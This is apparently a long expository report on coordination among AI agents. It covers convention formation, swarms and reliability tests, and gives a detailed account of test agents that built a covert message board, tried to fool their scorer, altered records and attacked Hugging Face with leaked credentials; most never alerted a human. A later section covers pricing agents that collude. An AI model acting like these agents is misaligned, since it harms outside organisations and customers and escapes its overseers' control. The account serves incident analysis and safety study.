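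*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town built around shared places and records. Its agents can post on billboards and propose rules at a town hall. A proposal that gets 70% of the vote passes and changes the world for everyone. The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions. Four copies each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population, and agents behaved differently in the mixed town than agents on the same model did in the town that ran only that model. With only one town per condition, chance may account for some of the differences. Still, small early events can have large effects when all the agents read the same billboards and live under the same rules.

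Coordination also depends on what a trace reveals. In Anthropic's overloaded job queue, an agent whose request was refused could tell that the queue was busy, but not who else was waiting or whether they would take turns. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for taking turns, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions, motivations and willingness to collaborate.

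### Conventions that grow from pairs

A *convention* is a way of acting that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it, such as driving on the left. A government can impose a convention, but one can also develop from many separate encounters in which nobody is thinking about the whole group.

Researchers use the *naming game* to study how agents coordinate. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with groups of 24 language-model agents. In each step, a program paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, including its partners' choices. The instructions never mentioned a wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

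Matches were rare at first. Then one letter became more common than the others, and soon every agent was choosing it. Three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached agreement by about round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

The letters were not equally likely to be chosen, even when single agents had no clear preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause of this bias in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Its choices were still balanced on the second move, but M's share rose to about 56% on the third.

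The bias came from how the model responded to its own history. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, failing both times, an agent chose Q 45% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the mirror-image history (M against Q, then Q against M) would choose M 45% of the time, but it chose M 85% of the time. Differences like this give M a few more successes, which later agents remember and copy. Testing one agent at the start would not have revealed the bias, so a developer who checks a model one instance at a time can miss biases that appear only in a group.

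The experimenters then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always chose the other letter. In theoretical models, the share of such agents needed is 10% to 40% of the group, and in an experiment with people it was about 25%. For language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. The 2% came from groups of 48, where one such agent was enough. That case used a shorter memory and a different time limit from the others, so comparisons between models are rough. Within each model, it consistently took more agents to overturn the letter that the group tended to favour.

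Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged. They note that a rule in the simulation keeps the last matching word after a success, which tilts later rounds towards that word. They also suspect that the models' training data described such games. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as wise, but fewer predicted how the whole game would end.

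In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a population, and they always answered one opponent. If agents had stuck with their first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Remembering the textbook answer also wouldn't explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn a settled convention, or why Llama 3.1 sometimes switched from one letter to another without any.

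The reply is convincing on which letter wins and how it can lose. It can't rule out that agents learned the general habit of matching from their training data, and the instructions rewarded matching anyway. For someone running thousands of agents, the origin of the habit may not matter much, since the agents coordinate either way. It matters more for predicting what agents will do, because a habit learned from training data could fail in situations that look nothing like a published game.

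### Matching with no channel

The naming game gives agents a history to learn from. Without a history, they can still do better than chance if some option stands out. A *focal point* is an option that agents choose when they cannot communicate, because each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous with the example of two people who must meet in New York but have not agreed where.

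Suppose two agents each pick from the same list, and each picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, without seeing the other's choice. Their chance of matching is

$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If two agents choose independently among ten equally likely options, the chance that they pick the same one is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.10$. If one option instead has probability 0.6 and the other nine share the remaining 0.4 equally, the chance rises to $0.6^2 + 9 \times 0.044^2$, or about 0.38. The agents still don't communicate; they match more often because the same model gave them the same uneven preferences.

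This shared habit becomes a focal point once the agents reason about each other. An agent that knows its partner picks the favourite 60% of the time should pick it every time, which raises the chance of a match to 60%. If both agents reason this way, they always match.

Shared preferences are essential. If the second agent runs on another model and has a different favourite, which it also picks with probability 0.6, the chance of a match falls to about 0.07, lower than if both agents picked at random. The two driving models with opposite rules for ambulances have the same problem.

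Flint Ashery and colleagues saw something like a focal point when they let agents choose from the whole alphabet. The groups settled on "A" every time, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it on their first move. The experiment doesn't show whether those agents expected their partner to choose "A" or simply liked it. Habit alone seems to explain some other matches. In an Anthropic writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject and there was no reward for agreeing.

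The same habit causes problems when agents should choose differently. Suppose ten agents must cover ten jobs and each picks one without consulting the others. If they pick evenly at random, they cover about 6.5 jobs on average. If each agent has a 0.6 probability of picking one particular job, they cover about 4.3, and six of them typically end up on that job. The clash over branch names among Anthropic's game-building agents was a mild case of this.

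### Training models to work in groups

Until recently, developers coordinated AI agents by telling one copy of a model that it was the manager and the others that they were specialists. Epoch AI, a research institute, expects such fixed roles to give way to models trained to start and coordinate as many instances as a task needs.

*Reinforcement learning* has a model attempt a task, scores the result, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually, a single agent works alone. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in September 2026 interviews, collected by the newsletter Understanding AI, that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-5.6 also lists coordinating several agents among the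 abilities the company trained into the model.

Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. They also seemed to default to working alone. Brown mainly attributes the improvement to the models becoming more general and more powerful. OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell how much came from better models and how much from changes in the training.

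Deciding which agents to reward is likely to be difficult. If ten agents succeed together, a single score doesn't show which of them helped, and an agent that did nothing gets the same reward as the one that found the answer. If the blog gu-log (2026) describes it correctly, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 avoids part of this problem because its developers trained only the coordinator and kept the subagents frozen. Any improvement must therefore come from better delegation.

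Group training also gives agents more freedom over how they organise. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, 许's Chinese account of one of the interviews, reports Brown's view that agents can form their own division of labour, checks and hierarchy. It also reports his warning that highly cooperative agents can use these skills to pursue the wrong reward as easily as the right task.

### What more agents buy

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a *swarm* (a large group of agents that divide up work) had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The swarm had 10,000 agents and used 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, one agent at the same pace would have needed about a century to do the same work.

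In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown describes this as a way to get answers sooner. He says reasoning models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so it helps to have many agents think at once. The method is less efficient than one long train of thought because no agent has all the context. Brown gave it less than 10% of the credit for the mathematical result and most of the rest to the strength of the model. He had no evidence that the job needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that expensive comparison.

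Economists measure how much crowding slows progress with a number $\lambda$, the "stepping on toes" parameter. In the standard form, $N$ workers make progress as fast as $N^\lambda$ workers would if nobody got in anyone's way. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, a hundred agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI also describes, fit this pattern. The largest gain came in going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up given more time.

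It is less clear whether teams can do anything that one agent cannot do given enough time. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study that gave single agents and five kinds of team the same amount of computing on two sets of reasoning problems. The single agent was nearly always as good or better, because each handoff between team members can lose information. Teams did better when the input was badly garbled. But a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley found that teams scored higher on some tests even when single agents had ample time, and finished one task that no single agent completed. Its teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way. The Stanford problems involved only text-based reasoning, which may explain the different results. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create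 Superintelligence?*, Naam concludes that the evidence so far shows large gains in speed and quickly shrinking gains on harder problems, though he admits that the data are limited.

Comparisons can easily make a swarm of agents look better than it is, as Anthropic's search for security faults shows. The company gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find faults in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. Using the Claude Mythos Preview model, the swarm found 266 faults, while separate agents running the same model, each assigned its own section of code, found 21.

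The swarm found nearly thirteen times as many faults as the separate agents but used about four times as many tokens, so its lead per token was about threefold. The separate agents had to search the core code, while about half of the swarm's finds were outside it. Counting only the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere, and a fairer test would have given the separate agents the same freedom. Only 12 faults appeared on both lists, so running both methods found more than either alone. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of fault.

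### Why agents with one goal get in each other's way

Agents building a program together can break each other's work with their changes, whereas an agent that misses a fault during a search doesn't undo what the others find. Anthropic tested this kind of joint building by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to make a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, again with a forum and a shared code repository.

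The agents submitted their work as *pull requests*, proposals to merge a change into the shared version of the program. As the groups grew, the share of requests that were merged into the game fell, and it fell steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents on these two models opened 876 and 980 requests and closed few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

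Coordination gets harder partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160, so eight times as many agents means about 70 times as many pairs whose changes could clash. An agent working toward a successful game can't tell from that goal alone which file to leave untouched. It needs to know what the others are about to do, and their plans may change by the time it has read them. Anthropic notes that passing on context takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it, whereas people often spend a lot of time in meetings before they start. An agent that starts work without coordinating first saves effort but leaves the others to deal with the result.

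Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly by keeping to their own files. This avoids clashes, but it also means the models work together very little. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared files extensively and got its changes merged, which suggests that the difficulty of doing both is not permanent.

Putting an agent in charge didn't help much. Anthropic tried one prompt that told agents to form teams, another that specified the teams, and a third that made one agent the chief executive, and the results were similar. All the games were poor, with baffling interfaces and speeds too slow or too fast to play comfortably. The test is therefore better evidence of how agents merge code than of how a good team would perform. Still, an assigned leader only settles who owns each task. It doesn't keep 80 agents informed about one another's changes or give any of them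 a better sense of what makes a game fun.

### Knowing whom to believe

Agents that share information also have to judge whether the reports they receive are reliable. In one Anthropic test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing the faster of two routes, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might lie. The agent could find the liar only by noticing which reports contradicted the others.

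Newer models did better. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The agents had all the information they needed to identify the liar, but the weaker ones kept using its reports.

A second test, the *hidden profile*, comes from research on human committees. In an invented example, four agents must hire either Cara or Dev. All four know three good things about Cara and one about Dev. Each agent also knows one further good thing about Dev that the others don't. Each agent therefore starts with three points for Cara and two for Dev, although the group knows five for Dev. They will choose well only if they share their private facts and take one another's seriously.

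Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind, 400 times for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the judgement itself was easy. The groups failed because members kept facts back or did not insist on them once the others seemed to agree, as human groups also do.

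Making agents more suspicious would not fix both problems, because the agent whose claim nobody else makes is lying in the scout test but has the deciding fact in the hidden profile. One difference is that the other scouts' reports contradict the liar, whereas nobody in the committee has evidence against the private fact. An agent could therefore distrust claims that other observations contradict and stay open to claims that nobody else can check. That rule would do well in both tests, but a liar who knew it could get around it by lying only about things that no other agent had seen.

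## How isolated test agents organised the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they found each other, set up a message board and used it to divide the work.

The most detailed account of the agents' coordination is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

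### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a target program to obtain a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with different computing budgets, and many ran for days. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities.

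Many of the tasks had no proper solution. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to break in. These tasks were included unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version have never been solved by any model.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and OpenAI had given the agents no messaging tool for this test. But they all installed software from the same package store, a program called Artifactory, which did not hide one user's activity from another.

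### The first request for help

Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents' downloads in the store. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, a few were leaving each other messages there. About five hours later, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the board that most of the others would use. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program threw away the output of the flaw the agent had to use. It had also found that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see their names. It named one "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA".

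Most people would struggle to understand this request, but other agents often grasped such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared the missing context because they were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks. This similarity made the channel more useful, since an agent could leave out whatever the others would infer.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One new arrival reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files. The test included "tens of thousands" of agents, so if that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part.

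### A shared aim built on a mistake

Within an hour, an agent posted a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, any agent could then have passed by submitting its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also read the record of their actions. They expected it to fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, though OpenAI was not running that check.

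The agents called themselves "poisoned" once the flag appeared in their record, because they thought the scorer would find it there. They began looking for a general way to make a pass look legitimate. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some to alter the records, and some to interfere with the scorer. These projects made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face.

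The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not report back that the flag alone had been enough. Agreement among the agents on the board was also weak evidence, because they had read the same paper and nearly all ran on the same model.

### Coordinators and assignments

About ten hours after the board started, a second agent with PHASEONE10841's task joined it. This agent also called itself PHASEONE, with a different ending, and had a much larger budget. The first PHASEONE sent it a file of findings and handed over its work. The second thought too many agents were duplicating each other's work, so it began assigning tasks.

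The second PHASEONE sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the second PHASEONE. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

The arrangement resembles Smith's contract net from the previous section, except that instead of bidding, agents offered help and stated their remaining budget. Smith had programmed his machines to do this, whereas these agents worked it out themselves. Nobody had appointed the second PHASEONE, and there is no sign that it could punish a refusal. It had a large budget and a useful file, and the other agents were willing to take instructions.

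Together, the agents reached some goals that a single agent probably could not have. For instance, they built easier versions of many target programs and learned part of the command that ran the scorer. But they had not found a general way past the scorer by July 13, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The check the agents were trying to defeat did not exist, so they could not have gained anything by coordinating on it, however well they did so.

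### Holds, mailboxes and signatures

The agents quickly developed conventions. They started message names with "zz" because the tool they used to read the store listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages first. They labelled questions, answers and results, and split large files into pieces that others could reassemble. They called an agent in charge of something shared its "owner". They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action.

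These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was allowed to update a shared file. The file disappeared, and B did not respond. Its teammate D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. B later returned and thanked D.

At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had changed its team's files despite its HOLD, so a job was about to run the wrong code. Anyone could ignore a HOLD, and an agent that had not read the latest messages might not know there was one.

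The convention of using mailboxes failed at first and then spread. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a folder for messages addressed to it and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had grown too long. It waited another five hours for its first reply. Later, an agent saw a newer mailbox, copied the idea, and eventually collected 124 entries in its own. This was a coordination game, since a mailbox is useful only if others expect its owner to read it. Unlike the agents in the naming game, these agents could state the rule openly, but stating it did not make others follow it.

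Identity was also a problem, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that the other didn't want. Agents then began signing important messages with a secret key, so that others could check that a message came from the agent that had earlier claimed the name. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A signature could not show that the sender's plan was sensible, and at least one agent appears to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

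Bad information also spread. When some agents' sandboxes restarted unexpectedly, other agents announced patterns based on very little data. One agent predicted a wave of restarts and convinced others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at that time.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own run. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would message the board when the scorer ran. The agent that left it would have stopped by then, so only the others could benefit, and a malfunction could make that agent fail. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. The second PHASEONE later assigned agents to recruit more volunteers, and on July 11 one volunteer's program sent back the beginning of the scorer's command.

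Other agents tried to shut down their own target programs to see whether easier ones would replace them. An agent whose attempt failed would almost certainly fail its task. A coordinator told one volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer agreed to such a test, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed the volunteer to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer was already poisoned and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have gone ahead, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm this.

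By their own estimates, the agents often gave up little in making this sacrifice. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, so ending its run early loses 0.02 expected passes. If the experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each, it would gain them 0.3 expected passes. The sacrifice is then worthwhile if the agent values another agent's success at least a fifteenth as much as its own. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned similarly: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

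Agents sometimes put their own tasks ahead of the group. The one that proposed the message-sending program removed its own copy minutes before submitting, because it judged that what the others would learn did not justify the risk to its task. Still, Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly. Sharing a discovery on the board took little effort, and the agent that shared it could still use it. In GovSim's fishing lake, by contrast, one agent's catch left less for the rest.

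The experiments sometimes ended runs. One volunteer announced a test and never reported back, and within about ten minutes others had warned everyone not to repeat it.

### The turn to an outside company

On July 9, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another AI model's attempts at a similar test. It asked the board for login credentials, and other agents started looking. The next day, an agent called 38148c found and posted working credentials that users had accidentally exposed online.

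Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to extract data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. New coordinators divided them into "lanes" for different parts of the attack. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

Wijk and colleagues report that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board, or nearly 60%, took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part. The second figure is a better measure of how readily agents joined, because some of the 1,200 were not running at the time. Some participants may have helped only briefly.

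According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and limited internal data. They found little that helped them fool the scorer. Around 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. All eleven leading coordinators that investigators had identified were gone by early that morning. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Losing the coordinators may have helped weaken the attack, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that the effect of this loss is hard to isolate.

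### Reasons, doubts and refusals

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
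| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents that joined the attack did so because they thought it might help with the test, and only a quarter cited an assignment. Many had no clear idea how it would help; some, for example, hoped that Hugging Face hosted part of the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

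The agents generally knew they were acting outside the limits of their task. Some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third had access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner to request access. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, 38148c, vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. The third agent obeyed, following the same convention that had helped organise the attack.

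None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

### Why so many agents took part

Impossible tasks are the best-supported explanation for why agents started looking for a way around the test. OpenAI found that the unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If both figures count distinct tasks, agents discussed at most 15 of the other 700. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. These are correlations, and nobody has reported running the same test without the impossible tasks. Still, the link is strong enough to make unsolvable tasks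 a poor choice for testing persistent agents.

But an agent can also give up on an impossible task. OpenAI attributes the cheating partly to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed past training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating had increased over time. This finding supports the explanation but does not show how much of the July behaviour reward hacking accounts for.

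The collaboration training described in the previous section could explain why agents turned to each other. During training, some models learned to use improvised channels when OpenAI's official messaging tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training with the official tool, but it has not reported testing this by training an otherwise identical model without the tool.

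The share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after the successful method appeared on the board. One plausible reason is that agents followed the example of others, but the message also gave each agent a practical reason to join, since an attack that had seemed speculative now worked. To separate the two effects, researchers could show single agents the same method with and without evidence that others were using it. Nobody has reported doing this for the July agents.

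These explanations are compatible, and each seems to account for a different part of the sequence. Agents given impossible tasks looked for another route, reward-seeking kept them going, and their training made other agents an obvious source of help. Agents that arrived later then found a method on the board and many others already using it.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, with different instructions and software around it. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software from its public products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. These conditions therefore matter a great deal, but the experiment does not show which of the four causes drove the original attack. It also doesn't show that the same instructions would still restrain a model while hundreds of other agents urged it to join an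 attack.

### The limits of the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed to answer seven questions about a period that OpenAI had chosen, and nearly all their evidence comes from July 7 to July 13. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

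OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the three investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that the need to keep companies willing to invite outside researchers influenced some of their decisions about drafts and redactions.

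There was so much data that the investigators had to rely heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One described an agent's deceptive conduct without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident they would have detected any. They also warn that the summaries may make the coordination look more impressive than it was.

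Critics argue that the team was too small, the scope too narrow, and OpenAI's control too great for the inquiry to count as independent. They also point out that using a participant to investigate its fellow participants would fail in the most dangerous case, where the models were colluding. These objections are serious, especially about motives and what happened outside the chosen week. In OpenAI's favour, it invited the investigators back twice and gave them much better data. The transcripts from the first two visits covered only about 30% of the activity in the attack. With the final set, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent.

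The existence of the board and the approximate number of messages rest on stored data and simple text searches. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on a language model's judgement of what counted as taking part, which included activities such as searching for Hugging Face credentials. The agents' motives are less certain still because they depend on an AI's reading of what other AIs wrote.

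### Message boards before and after

Agents had used a message board before the one in July. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and by late May an internal team at OpenAI had noticed the activity. On June 27, security staff traced a warning to agents using the store as a board during ExploitGym, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

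OpenAI replaced the store on July 6, after the agents' traffic had overloaded it, and this erased their messages. By July 8 the agents had a message board again, with messages written in folder names instead of in files. According to OpenAI, part of the research model's training took place while the earlier board existed. Its instances may therefore have shared a habit of posting messages, learned in training, that erasing the board did not remove.

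On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that agents in the earlier attack had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups did not need to run at the same time or on the same model, because the shared environment preserved the first group's work.

Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. The investigators also mention reports that other companies' agents have done so. Improvised boards therefore seem to recur, while an attack on this scale is much rarer. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, although agents in other companies' tests have also broken into real organisations (see the section on AI systems that test one another).

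## How competing AI agents come to collude

Sellers of the same product compete for customers, but they all earn more if nobody cuts prices. Sellers who agree to keep prices high form a *cartel*, while economists use the term *tacit collusion* for keeping prices high without an agreement. In experiments, AI agents that set prices have done both.

### When a high price can last

Suppose two camera dealers, Ana and Ben, sell the same lens, which costs them $100. Customers buy from whichever dealer is cheaper and split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $140, each sells five lenses a day and makes $200. If Ana cuts her price to $139, she sells all ten and makes $390. Ben can then cut his to $138, and the undercutting can continue until both charge about $100 and earn almost nothing. Economists call this kind of price-setting contest Bertrand competition.

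When the contest repeats, fear of a price war can prevent the first cut. Suppose $n$ sellers share a total profit of $M$ per round. Each keeps the high price until someone cuts it, and then sells at cost for ever. Let $d$ be the value a seller places on a dollar in the next round, compared with a dollar now. A seller that keeps the high price earns $M/n$ in every round. One that undercuts by a cent earns nearly all of $M$ once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price pays when

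$$\frac{M/n}{1-d} \ge M, \quad \text{that is, when } d \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Two sellers need a $d$ of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. The requirement rises because a seller with a fifth of the market has more to gain from taking all of it than a seller with half.

In practice, sellers are usually patient enough to collude. A seller that discounts the future by 10% a year and sets prices daily has a $d$ of about 0.9997, which is high enough to sustain collusion among more than 3,000 sellers. But the formula assumes that rivals respond in the next round. If a cheater gets $k$ rounds of extra sales before rivals respond, the condition becomes $d^k \ge 1 - 1/n$. Five sellers with a $d$ of 0.95 can then sustain collusion if $k$ is four, but not if it is five.

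The sellers must also settle on a price. Any price above cost, up to the monopoly price (what a single owner of all the sellers would charge), passes the same test. They may need a focal point, such as a round number, to choose among these prices.

Researchers often measure the result with a collusion index, which shows how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

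$$\Delta = \frac{\text{profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}.$$

If each seller earns 35, and would earn 20 under competition and 40 under monopoly, the index is $(35-20)/(40-20) = 0.75$. The index measures the sellers' gain, which can differ from the customers' loss. A price above the monopoly level drives away so many customers that profits fall, so the index falls even though the remaining customers pay more.

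### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each of 15 possible prices, given what both programs had charged in the previous round. It chose prices at random at first, updated one estimate after every round, and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

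The two products differed slightly, so the more expensive seller kept some customers. Each unit cost 1 to supply, and the price would have been about 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The programs usually settled between those prices, with a collusion index of 0.70 to 0.90 depending on how they learned. In the main example, the index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

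To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other then cut its own price by about 13%. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases, and by 3% to 4% on average.

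This test matters because high prices can also come from poor learning. In 2008, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that learning programs kept prices high even when they had no memory and no concern for future profit. Such programs can't punish a rival or fear punishment, so they had probably just failed to find a better strategy. (Two simple programs can also drive prices up by reacting mechanically to each other, as the next section describes.)

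Calvano and colleagues checked for this. When they removed their programs' memory, prices came close to the competitive level. When they lowered $d$ to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, and the coarse list of allowed prices could account for most of what remained. In about half of the sessions in the main example, each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's. When a strategy was not a best reply, the program usually lost very little by using it.

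The case for genuine collusion is therefore strong, with two qualifications. The programs very rarely had a best reply to every situation, including prices they seldom encountered. The index also rose slightly as $d$ approached zero. Theory doesn't predict this rise, and Calvano and colleagues attribute it to a side effect on learning.

The more practical objection was that the programs learned too slowly. In one typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than a year and a half if they set one price a minute. Few companies would let a program experiment on their customers for that long, although prices started rising much earlier.

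### Language models as sellers

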